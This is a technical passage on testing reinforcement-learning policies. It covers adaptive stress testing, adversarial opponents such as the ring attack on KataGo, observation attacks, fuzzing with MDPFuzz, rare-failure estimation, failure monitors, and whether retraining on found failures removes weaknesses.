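For example, a single violent gust with a probability of one in a million might make a drone crash. If there is one step of calm air before it and one after, each with a probability of 0.9, the sequence has a log-probability of −14.0. Three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.05, might also cause a crash, and their log-probability is −9.0. Adaptive stress testing favours the moderate gusts because they are about 150 times as likely. An attacker that only minimises the return might choose the violent gust if it led to a slightly lower return.

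This search is also a reinforcement-learning problem. The searcher receives a reward of log *p*(*w*ₜ) at each step and a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. The penalty can depend on how close the episode came to failure, measured for example by the smallest distance between two aircraft. The method can therefore use the oracle and a measure of distance to failure instead of the reward used to train the policy. This would help in tasks such as Cart Pole, where every success has the same return.

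The tester has to supply realistic probabilities. If the tester models gusts as independent when real gusts come in groups, the search may rank the failures wrongly. The most likely failure is only one of many possible failures, so its probability is not the policy's overall failure rate.

### Adversarial opponents

An opponent can make a policy fail without falsifying an observation or applying an outside force. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated games between two human-like robots. For one game, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, they kept a trained runner fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it.

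The new blocker won 86 percent of the games without learning to stand up. It lay on the ground in unusual positions, and the runner fell over by itself. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time. The blocker therefore won mainly by influencing what the runner observed, although every observation was accurate.

A policy that performs well in ordinary games can still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their opponent won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human player, yet human amateurs could beat the opponent. Its most effective strategy was to set up a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly judged to be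 safe. Human experts later learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences: extra training on hand-built positions that contain the pattern, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, most of which used variations of the same ring-shaped pattern.

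Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so a search over official starting states has nothing to vary. But a tester can use the position just before KataGo's mistake as a test input. If KataGo could still have won from there, the loss is avoidable. An adversarial opponent can thus supply inputs for later, ordinary tests. Tseng and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely too heavily on these inputs, because a policy can learn to handle the recorded positions and still lose to a new version of the attack.

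Kang and colleagues describe ARTS, a method that tests cooperative policies by making a chosen share of the agents act against the rest of the team. The other agents then have to cope with behaviour they would rarely encounter if the whole team followed its trained policies.

### Random steering errors are not an attack

Pang and colleagues' experiment with forced steering errors in CARLA can look like a test of resistance to attack. The table gives their results for all five proportions of altered frames.

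| Share of frames with forced steering | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

The policy recovered well from these slips, but nobody chose the frames to do as much damage as possible. An attacker might wait until the car was passing a lorry and then force one turn towards it.

Such an attack could still often succeed despite the 1 percent result. Each run contains 200 possible single errors, a left or a right turn in any of the 100 frames. No collisions occurred in 1,000 runs, so the 95 percent upper limit on the collision rate for a random error is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, an average of 0.6 of the 200 possible errors in each run would be dangerous, so 60 percent of the runs could have contained one moment at which a single wrong turn would have caused a collision.

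The results for larger shares have the same limitation. Forced turns partly cancel out if half are to the left and half to the right, but an attacker could force 50 turns in the same direction and steer the car off the road. *ARB4WM* mentions that well-timed attacks on observations can do lasting harm even if they change only a few frames.

### Freedom, realism and cost

In BipedalWalker, a search over starting states chooses 15 numbers once. An observation attacker can change 24 numbers at each of 300 steps, or 7,200 numbers in all. If each number had only two possible values, the search would have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, options and the attacker about 10²¹⁶⁷.

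These counts exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because the size of each change also matters. The search can replace flat ground with stairs, while the attacker may only be able to shift a joint angle slightly. If the limit on the size of each change were zero, the attacker would have no influence, however many numbers it had access to.

An adversarial attacker needs better guidance than the reward-lowering search because it has more numbers to choose. A small random change to 7,200 numbers is noise, which the policies in the 2021 experiments partly withstood. Gradients show how to change each observation, and a learned attacker receives a separate reward for every step. The reward-lowering search receives only one return per episode, which is more useful for choosing 15 numbers than for choosing 7,200.

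A failure found by searching over starting states can happen without any interference if the starting state is realistic, so it shows that the policy is weak under some ordinary conditions. A failure under an observation attack shows that certain errors in the sensor readings can make the policy fail. Such a failure may be possible only if someone controls the sensors, because an attacker can change each reading separately and reverse the change a moment later, whereas real sensor errors often last for several steps and affect related readings together.

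The limit ε strongly affects the result, and in these experiments it doesn't come from a real sensor. Andam and colleagues used the standard limits from earlier work so that they could compare results. A tester who wants to know how a particular robot will cope with its sensors' errors would need to measure those errors and set ε accordingly.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a failure shows |
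|---|---|---|
| Reward-lowering search | Control of the start, the return and an oracle | A weakness in ordinary conditions, if the input is realistic and solvable |
| Gradient-based observation attack | The network's weights and control of the observations | A weakness against small errors chosen for this network |
| Learned observation attack | Many runs, control of the observations, the true states and the rewards | A weakness against small errors planned over the whole episode |
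| Adaptive stress testing | Control of the disturbances, their probabilities and an oracle | A failure that is likely compared with others, if the probabilities are right |
| Adversarial opponent | Many games against the fixed policy | A weakness that another agent can exploit within the rules |

Thorough adversarial testing takes a lot of computing time. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 CPU-hours for each policy, or 58 days on one processor. An attacker took 24 minutes on average with the RS attack and no more than 43 minutes on average with either type of learned attack. The total is high because the attacks are sensitive to their settings and the researchers tried many of them. Kang and colleagues' searches over starting states took twelve hours each, or 60 hours for five repetitions, though the hardware and tasks differed too much for an exact comparison.

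### Does passing one test predict passing the other?

In principle, a policy can pass either test and fail the other. A robot that always performs the same sequence of movements is immune to observation attacks because it ignores its observations, but it will fall on most courses. Another robot might walk perfectly on every course when its observations are accurate, but fall as soon as they are slightly wrong. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives an exact example with three states, in which the optimal policy received no reward under attack while a policy that chose its actions at random was unaffected.

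Showing that a policy never fails from any valid start under the best observation attack would also show that it never fails from those starts without an attack, since the attacker could have left the observations unchanged. Real tests provide much weaker evidence because they use attackers that may not be the best and measure the average return from random starts.

An average can also hide rare failures in an adversarial evaluation. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the returns. Kang and colleagues' BipedalWalker policy fell over from 1.6 percent of the starts, and falls that rare would hardly affect the interquartile mean. A policy could therefore do very well in such an evaluation and still always fail from some region of starts.

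The 2026 results also give some evidence on the reverse question, whether ordinary performance predicts performance under attack. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between normal return and return under the strongest attack was −0.29 in HalfCheetah, −0.45 in Hopper and −0.31 in Walker2d (1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 reversed ones). With only eight methods, none of these values is clearly different from zero, but a high normal return was evidently not a sign of resistance. All eight methods were designed to resist attacks, so the relationship could be different among ordinary policies.

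Training with random errors does not guarantee robustness to adversarial ones either. *Admissable* (2026) compares policies trained with sensor readings missing at random with policies trained with an adversary choosing which readings to remove. The policies trained against the adversary did better under adversarial removal in Hopper, Walker and Ant. In Ant, the policy trained with randomly missing readings did very badly.

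Neither Kang and colleagues nor Andam and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same policies, so the strength of the link is unknown. Some link is plausible, because a robot that barely clears a pit might fall if the pit were slightly wider or its distance reading slightly wrong. A tester could look for this by running an observation attack from starts that the search found to be nearly failing, instead of random ones.

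The choice of test should depend on what could go wrong. In a closed warehouse, a robot's loads and routes vary but nobody is likely to tamper with its sensors, so a search over starting states is the natural first test. Adaptive stress testing suits a drone that flies in changing weather because it can draw on wind records. Observation attacks are appropriate when someone could interfere with the sensors, or when failure would be unacceptable even under an unlikely combination of sensor errors. If other people or programs could gain from the policy's mistakes, as in a game or a market, the tester should train an opponent against it.

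## What the failures found say about worst-case behaviour

Suppose a delivery drone always earns the same return from the same start. A search runs 10,000 starts, and the lowest return it finds is 35 points. The drone's lowest return over all valid starts must therefore be 35 or less. In general, if a search runs the valid test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

$$\min_{x\in X} G_\pi(x)\;\le\;\min_{i=1,\dots,n} G_\pi(x_i)$$

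The lowest return found is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the policy can do at least this badly. The bound holds however the search chose its inputs, though a poor search can leave it far above the true minimum.

The search doesn't establish a lower bound on the drone's return. The 10,000 results don't rule out another start that leads to a return of −50. They also don't show how likely the drone is to meet the start that earned 35, which could happen every morning or never.

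MDPFuzz is not designed to find the lowest possible return. It sets failing mutants aside instead of mutating them further. If the drone clips a fence and scores 35, for example, the search doesn't check whether a slightly different start leads to a worse crash. A tester who wants a tighter bound on the worst-case return could mutate failing inputs too.

For regret, a failure found in testing gives a lower bound on the worst case, rather than the upper bound it gives for reward. If a reference policy earns 140 points more than the tested policy from some start, the tested policy's largest regret is at least 140.

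### When a search finds nothing

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MDPFuzz can't find every failing input or show that a policy is correct. A search that finds no failures may have missed the inputs that cause them.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing, then reran each policy from all the starts where it had fallen during training. This usually found a failure much sooner than random testing did. One policy, however, had learned to handle all of its old starts but still fell from others, which random testing eventually found.

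Lin and colleagues point out that a policy that passes the hardest inputs can still fail on easier ones, so testing only the hardest inputs can miss failures.

The number of tests in an unsuccessful search can also be misleading. If a search makes 4,000 mutants from 1,000 random inputs, many of the mutants closely resemble each other and the inputs they came from. Only the 1,000 random inputs are independent samples from a known distribution, so only they can be used to calculate a statistical limit on the failure rate.

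### When outcomes vary by chance

In a simulator with random events, the lowest recorded return is partly due to bad luck. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a true average return of 200, and single returns are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 30. If each input is run once, the lowest return will typically be about 103, even though no input is worse than any other.

A tester can correct this bias by rerunning the chosen input and averaging only the new returns. The average must exclude the original 103 because the tester picked the input for that low result. With 20 new runs, the average in this example would probably be within about 13 points of 200. If the tester reruns 50 inputs and picks the one with the lowest new average, that average is biased too, and the chosen input needs another set of runs.

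A single return of 103 shows that the policy can score that low from that starting state, but its average return from there may differ. A report should specify whether "worst case" means the lowest single return or the lowest average return from any starting state.

If an input caused a collision during the search and then causes collisions in three of 20 new runs, its estimated failure probability from the new runs is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 38 percent.

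### Why a hit ratio is not a failure rate

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that input *x* leads to failure. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of drawing that input from a stated distribution, such as the conditions in which a robot will work, and let *q*(*x*) be the share of a search's tests that use it. Then

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_x p(x)f(x)\qquad\qquad \text{expected hit ratio}=\sum_x q(x)f(x)$$

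The failure rate in a search equals the failure rate under the stated distribution if the search runs each input as often as it occurs in that distribution. But a search is useful because it runs some inputs more often than that.

The BipedalWalker policy that Kang and colleagues tested failed on 1.6 percent of random inputs, while the hit ratio was 3.32 percent in MDPFuzz's search and 1.04 percent with the generative model. Reporting MDPFuzz's figure as the failure rate would make the policy look about twice as unreliable as it is under random inputs, and reporting the generative model's figure would make it look safer.

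When outcomes are random, the gap between the hit ratio (the share of test runs that fail) and the failure rate in use can be arbitrarily large. Uesato and colleagues show that a tester who knew *f*, the probability of failure on each input, would find a failure fastest by running the riskiest input repeatedly. If that input fails half the time, the hit ratio is about 50 percent, even if the policy almost never encounters that input in use.

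### What random testing adds

Random testing can limit the failure rate even when it finds nothing. Setting the chance of *n* passes in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* tests without a failure, 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate, because a policy with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5 percent of the time.

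| Random tests without a failure | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the tests never included rain, it doesn't cover driving in rain. It also assumes that the oracle recognises every failure and that the policy stays the same, so a developer who retrains the policy has to start counting again.

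Showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of tests. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that thinks one accident would cancel out the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so it shouldn't release its car unless the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

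In the Humanoid task, the policy with the median failure rate fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall, more than it took to train the policy. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between policies. Of 50 versions saved at different stages of training, 36 never failed during the evaluation, so random testing couldn't rank them against each other.

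A low failure rate doesn't limit how bad the rare failures are. A drone that fails in fewer than one in 100,000 flights may still crash into a crowd when it fails.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

#### Importance sampling

A tester can run risky inputs more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a chosen distribution *q* instead of the real distribution *p*, and gives each failure a weight:

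$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries a heavy load on 1 percent of its trips. A tester runs 500 trips with heavy loads and 500 with light ones. The robot fails on 50 of the heavy trips and none of the light ones, so the hit ratio is 5 percent. Heavy loads make up 50 percent of the tests but only 1 percent of real trips, so each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 percent.

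The estimate is correct on average if *q* gives every input that can cause a failure some chance of being chosen, but it can still be badly wrong in a single experiment. Suppose the robot also fails on one in 1,000 light trips, so that its true failure rate is about 0.2 percent. There is a 61 percent chance that all 500 light tests pass, in which case the tester will probably report about half the true rate. If one of them fails, its weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, raises the estimate from 0.1 to about 0.3 percent. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a badly chosen *q* can make the estimate much worse than ordinary random sampling would.

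Uesato and colleagues chose *q* with a failure predictor trained on earlier versions of the policy, which had failed more often. They drew starts at random and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A start with a predicted probability of 0.04 had a 20 percent chance of being kept, and one with 0.0001 had a 1 percent chance. The tests therefore included the riskier start 20 times as often as the other, and each failure from it counted a twentieth as much.

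In a driving task, importance sampling needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value 95 percent of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. In Humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000.

This approach depends on the earlier policies failing in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some dangerous starts, a small sample will often give too low an estimate. They suggest spending half the tests on ordinary random sampling, and using its estimate if it finds several failures and the importance sampling estimate otherwise. In the worst case, this takes twice as many tests as random sampling alone.

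Some methods apply the same idea to random events during the episode, such as gusts of wind. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a sampler whose choice at each step depends on the current state. They combine several sampling distributions because a policy may fail in several ways, and a single distribution may cover only some of them. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) also estimates the failure rate in the original environment, and contrasts this with an adversarial attack's search for the worst case.

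A tester can't easily apply these weights to MDPFuzz's list of failures. Calculating them requires the probability that the search would generate each input, and this probability changes whenever the pool grows. Even if the tester recorded it at every step, inputs far from the pool would have tiny probabilities and therefore huge weights, so the estimate would probably be useless.

#### Multilevel splitting

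Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that falls as an episode gets closer to failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the formula

$$P(c(x)<\epsilon)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\bigl(c(x)<\epsilon_k\,\big|\,c(x)<\epsilon_{k-1}\bigr)$$

where *c*(*x*) is the score, *ε* is the score below which the episode counts as a failure, and *ε*₁ to *ε*_K are decreasing thresholds that end at *ε*. The starting threshold *ε*₀ is infinite, so every input passes it.

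Suppose a drone comes within 10 metres of a building on one flight in ten. One in ten of those flights comes within 5 metres, one in ten of these comes within 2 metres, and one in ten of these ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. To estimate it, a tester would proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 starts at random and run them.
2. Count the flights that come within 10 metres, and keep those starts.
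3. Make small random changes to the kept starts until there are again 1,000 starts with flights that come within 10 metres.
4. Count how many of these come within 5 metres, and continue in the same way down to a collision.
5. Multiply the four shares.

About 100 of the 1,000 flights reach the next threshold each time, enough to estimate each share reasonably well. With 4,000 ordinary random tests, the tester would have only a 33 percent chance of seeing any collision. Splitting usually takes more than 4,000 runs, because some of the changed starts miss the threshold and don't count.

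*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses splitting to estimate how often small random changes to an input make a neural network fail. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies splitting to driving policies. Good thresholds are hard to guess, so a common version of splitting sets them during the search by discarding a fixed share of the inputs at each stage.

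Like the reward-lowering rule, splitting keeps inputs with low scores and makes small changes to them. But it compares every input with the same threshold rather than with its parent. It also accepts changes according to how likely the new input is in the real distribution, so the inputs at each stage remain a fair sample of those below the threshold. This lets splitting estimate a probability, which MDPFuzz can't do.

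Estimating the probability of failure through intermediate thresholds requires a gradual score, as much as MDPFuzz does. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns 500 points, so the return provides no such thresholds. Uesato and colleagues left these methods out of their comparison because they had only a yes-or-no failure signal. If the tester uses the return as the score, the method estimates the probability of a low return, which may differ from the probability of a collision.

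### What a guarantee would need

A tester can obtain a lower bound on the true minimum with two further pieces of information. The tests have to cover the whole input space, so that every valid input is within a distance *δ* of a tested one. The return also has to change by no more than *L* points per unit of distance. Then

$$\min_{x\in X}G_\pi(x)\;\ge\;\min_i G_\pi(x_i)-L\delta$$

Suppose a drone can start anywhere along a 100-metre line, and its return changes by at most 5 points for each metre the starting point moves. If the tester tries a starting point every 2 metres, including both ends, no possible start is more than 1 metre from a tested one. If the lowest return found is 60, the true minimum is between 55 and 60.

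Tests can cover the input space when the input has one or two numbers. For their replication of MDPFuzz, Mazouni, Spieker, Gotlieb and Acher ran a grid of four million Lunar Lander tests, using 2,000 values between −1,000 and 1,000 for each of the two numbers. No starting push was more than about 0.7 units from a tested one. With ten values for each of BipedalWalker's 15 numbers, the same approach would take 10¹⁵ tests.

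The limit *L* is harder to satisfy. In Lunar Lander, a tiny change to the push can turn a safe landing into a crash and lower the return by about 200 points, so no finite *L* applies to the whole input space. Even four million tests therefore can't rule out a narrow strip of crashes between two grid points. A tester would need a smoother measure, such as the lander's speed at touchdown, and even that could jump if the craft first hit a slope.

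MDPFuzz's sensitivity score is a measured rate of change in the return. The highest score that a search finds is only a lower bound on *L*, because the return may change faster where the search didn't test. Knowing *L* would require a proof about the policy and the simulator together, which a black-box tester can't produce.

If the set of possible inputs is finite and small enough, and the episodes are repeatable, the tester can run every input and find the exact minimum reward. In the same replication, Mazouni and colleagues enlarged the Taxi map so that testers couldn't list every state, but in a real application a small input space would be an advantage.

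### What the failures have in common

A developer may be able to recognise a coming failure from activity inside the network, without knowing every input that causes one. Pang and colleagues recorded which units were active during failures found by MDPFuzz, normal episodes, and episodes from randomly mutated starts. They then reduced the activations to two dimensions and plotted them. The failures were clearly separate from the normal episodes in all the models they tested, while the randomly mutated episodes mostly overlapped with the normal ones.

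The MDPFuzz paper concludes that its method reaches unusual parts of a model's internal logic that random mutation hardly ever reaches. The plots don't quite show this, because they compare failures found by MDPFuzz with random mutants, few of which would have failed. A robot that is falling over receives unusual observations, so its network will probably have unusual activations no matter which method found the fall. A fairer comparison would use failures found by random testing.

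Pang and colleagues then built a detector from 6,000 sets of activations, half of them from failures. It groups the activations into clusters and raises an alarm when a new set is too far from the normal clusters. They kept 20 percent of the data for testing. On that data, the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, was above 0.78 for every model (guessing would score 0.5).

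The detector's score may be too high. MDPFuzz found about 80 to 160 failures per model, so the 3,000 abnormal sets must include many from the same episodes. A random split would put some states from an episode in the training data and others in the test data, which would make the test easier than detecting a new failure. The detector also needs access to the network, although MDPFuzz doesn't.

#### Monitors trained on one method's failures

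Kang and colleagues trained six classifiers as monitors for BipedalWalker, one on the falls found by each testing method, including random testing. The monitors use only the policy's observations and actions. For each monitor, the researchers collected 3,000 sequences of 25 steps, using 70 percent for training and the rest for validation. Thirty percent of the sequences came from just before a fall, and the others from random points in successful episodes. The researchers then tested every monitor on the failures from all six methods.

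Accuracy was above 93 percent in all 30 combinations where the training and test failures came from different methods, and at least 95 percent in 23 of them. The false alarm rate on normal sequences was usually below 1 percent and never above 5.2 percent.

A monitor can have high accuracy and still miss many failures, because most of the sequences are normal. The lowest accuracy, 93.2 percent, came from a monitor trained on failures found by random testing and tested on those found by CureFuzz. It raised false alarms for only 0.24 percent of normal sequences, so nearly all its errors were missed falls. If 30 percent of the test sequences were falls, as in the full dataset, it missed about 22 percent of them.

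False alarms also matter more in use, where falls are rarer. Suppose this monitor checks each 300-step episode 12 times, once every 25 steps, and its errors are independent. It would raise a false alarm in about 2.8 percent of successful episodes. The policy falls in 1.6 percent of episodes, and the monitor would catch about 78 percent of those falls, so about two out of three alarms would be false.

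The experiment doesn't measure how early a monitor can give a warning. The robot may already be toppling in the last few steps, when a fall is easy to recognise but hard to prevent. A monitor can also learn only from the kinds of failure that testing has found, so it doesn't protect against kinds that every method missed.

### Does retraining remove the weakness?

Developers can also use the failures to improve the policy. Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu networks on 13,600 hand-labelled frames from failures and another 13,600 frames from random episodes. MDPFuzz then found 29 failures instead of 139. On 3,000 random starts that caused no collisions, the average return hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

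MDPFuzz found 110 fewer failures after retraining, which is good evidence that the policy improved on the inputs that MDPFuzz tends to reach. But Pang and colleagues used the same search before and after retraining, and they didn't report the failure rate on random inputs. Retraining may have eliminated the 110 failures, or it may have shifted some of them to inputs that the search seldom reaches.

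Kang and colleagues checked for this in BipedalWalker. They retrained the policy separately on the failures from each of the six methods, mixing 10,000 failure steps with 90,000 normal ones. The training algorithm sampled each failure step ten times as often as a normal step, so slightly more than half of the sampled steps came from failures. They then ran each method again for twelve hours, from the same starting inputs as before.

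They also ran each retrained policy on the 1,000 random inputs they had set aside, on which the original policy had failed 16 times. Their regression rate appears to be the share of those inputs that the policy passed before retraining and failed afterwards. The last two columns convert their percentages into counts.

| Source of the failures used for retraining | Change in failures found by the same method | Failures on 1,000 random inputs | New failures among them |
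|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| QD | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |

Retraining on MDPFuzz's failures fixed 12 of the original 16 failures and introduced 9 new ones. Retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures left the total at 16, but 14 of those failures were new. The failure rate can therefore stay the same even when almost all of the failing inputs change. With only 1,000 inputs, none of the changes in the total is clearly larger than chance would produce.

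#### Testing the retrained policy with a different method

Kang and colleagues then tested every retrained policy with all six methods. The next table shows three of them. A minus sign means the method found fewer failures than before retraining.

| Source of the failures used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | QD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% |
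| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% |
| QD | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% |

After the policy was retrained on failures found by quality-diversity (QD) search, the QD search found 41.5 percent fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 30.7 percent more and random testing 15.1 percent more. A developer who repeated only the QD search would have concluded that the policy had become much safer, even though its failure rate on random inputs had probably gone up.

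The QD search found fewer failures after almost any retraining. It found 57.7 percent fewer after retraining on CureFuzz's failures, although random testing found 47.8 percent more after the same retraining. When the QD search was used to compare all six sources of failures for retraining, QD's own failures ranked fifth. Kang and colleagues describe QD as giving the largest improvement because they compare each method's results on its own search.

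If the number of tests stayed about the same, the random-testing column is the best guide to the overall failure rate, because it counts thousands of failures from a fixed distribution. By this measure, retraining on failures from SeqDivFuzz, MDPFuzz and random testing helped, and retraining on the other three made the policy worse. But the two kinds of random test gave conflicting results for the policy retrained on random testing's failures, since the long test found 8.1 percent fewer failures while the count on the 1,000 saved inputs rose from 16 to 26.

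Retraining on the failures SeqDivFuzz found had the most consistent effect, reducing the number of failures that every method found. Kang and colleagues write that these reductions ranged from 17.5 to 79.5 percent, but their table shows 2.0 to 79.5 percent, with four of the six values below 17.5. The general finding holds with either range, but the benefit is often much smaller than the text suggests.

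SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 failures before retraining, compared with MDPFuzz's 8,952, so finding more failures evidently didn't make retraining more effective. Kang and colleagues attribute SeqDivFuzz's success to the variety of the failures it found, which is plausible but hard to confirm from one task. They don't report how much the results varied between runs or explain why the searches found fewer failures before retraining than in their main comparison, where MDPFuzz found 11,945.

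These results give reason to doubt that retraining has removed a weakness when the only evidence is a repeat of the same search. A new random test and at least one search not used in the retraining would provide stronger evidence. Even then, the claim should specify the weakness. It is easy to check that the robot no longer falls from any of the 85 starts, but checking that it no longer trips on stumps requires new tests with many different stumps.

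### What a test report should state

A list of failures is hard to interpret without information about how the tester found them. The table shows what a useful report would include, with invented entries for a warehouse robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input distribution | Loads and starting positions drawn from last year's records, with loads up to 500 kg |
| Budget | 3,000 random tests, then 20,000 tests in a reward-only search |
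| Failure rate in random testing | No failures in 3,000 tests, so a 95 percent upper limit of 0.1 percent |
| Lowest confirmed return | An average of 35 over 20 new runs from one start |
| Solvability check | The search found 52 failures. A reference policy passed 41 of those inputs, and the other 11 are unresolved |
| Kinds of failure | Hitting a shelf on a tight corner with a heavy load (49 failures), and reversing into a wall (3 failures) |

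The robot in this example rarely fails in ordinary conditions, but if the 41 confirmed failures include both kinds, it has at least two avoidable weaknesses. Its average return can be as low as about 35 from some starts, and might be lower from untested ones. The hit ratio, 52 in 20,000, is useful for judging the search but shouldn't be reported as the robot's failure rate.

The report should also identify the exact version of the policy. If the developer retrains the robot to take corners more slowly, the 3,000 random tests no longer give an upper bound on its failure rate, and the 52 old failures are useful only as inputs to test again.
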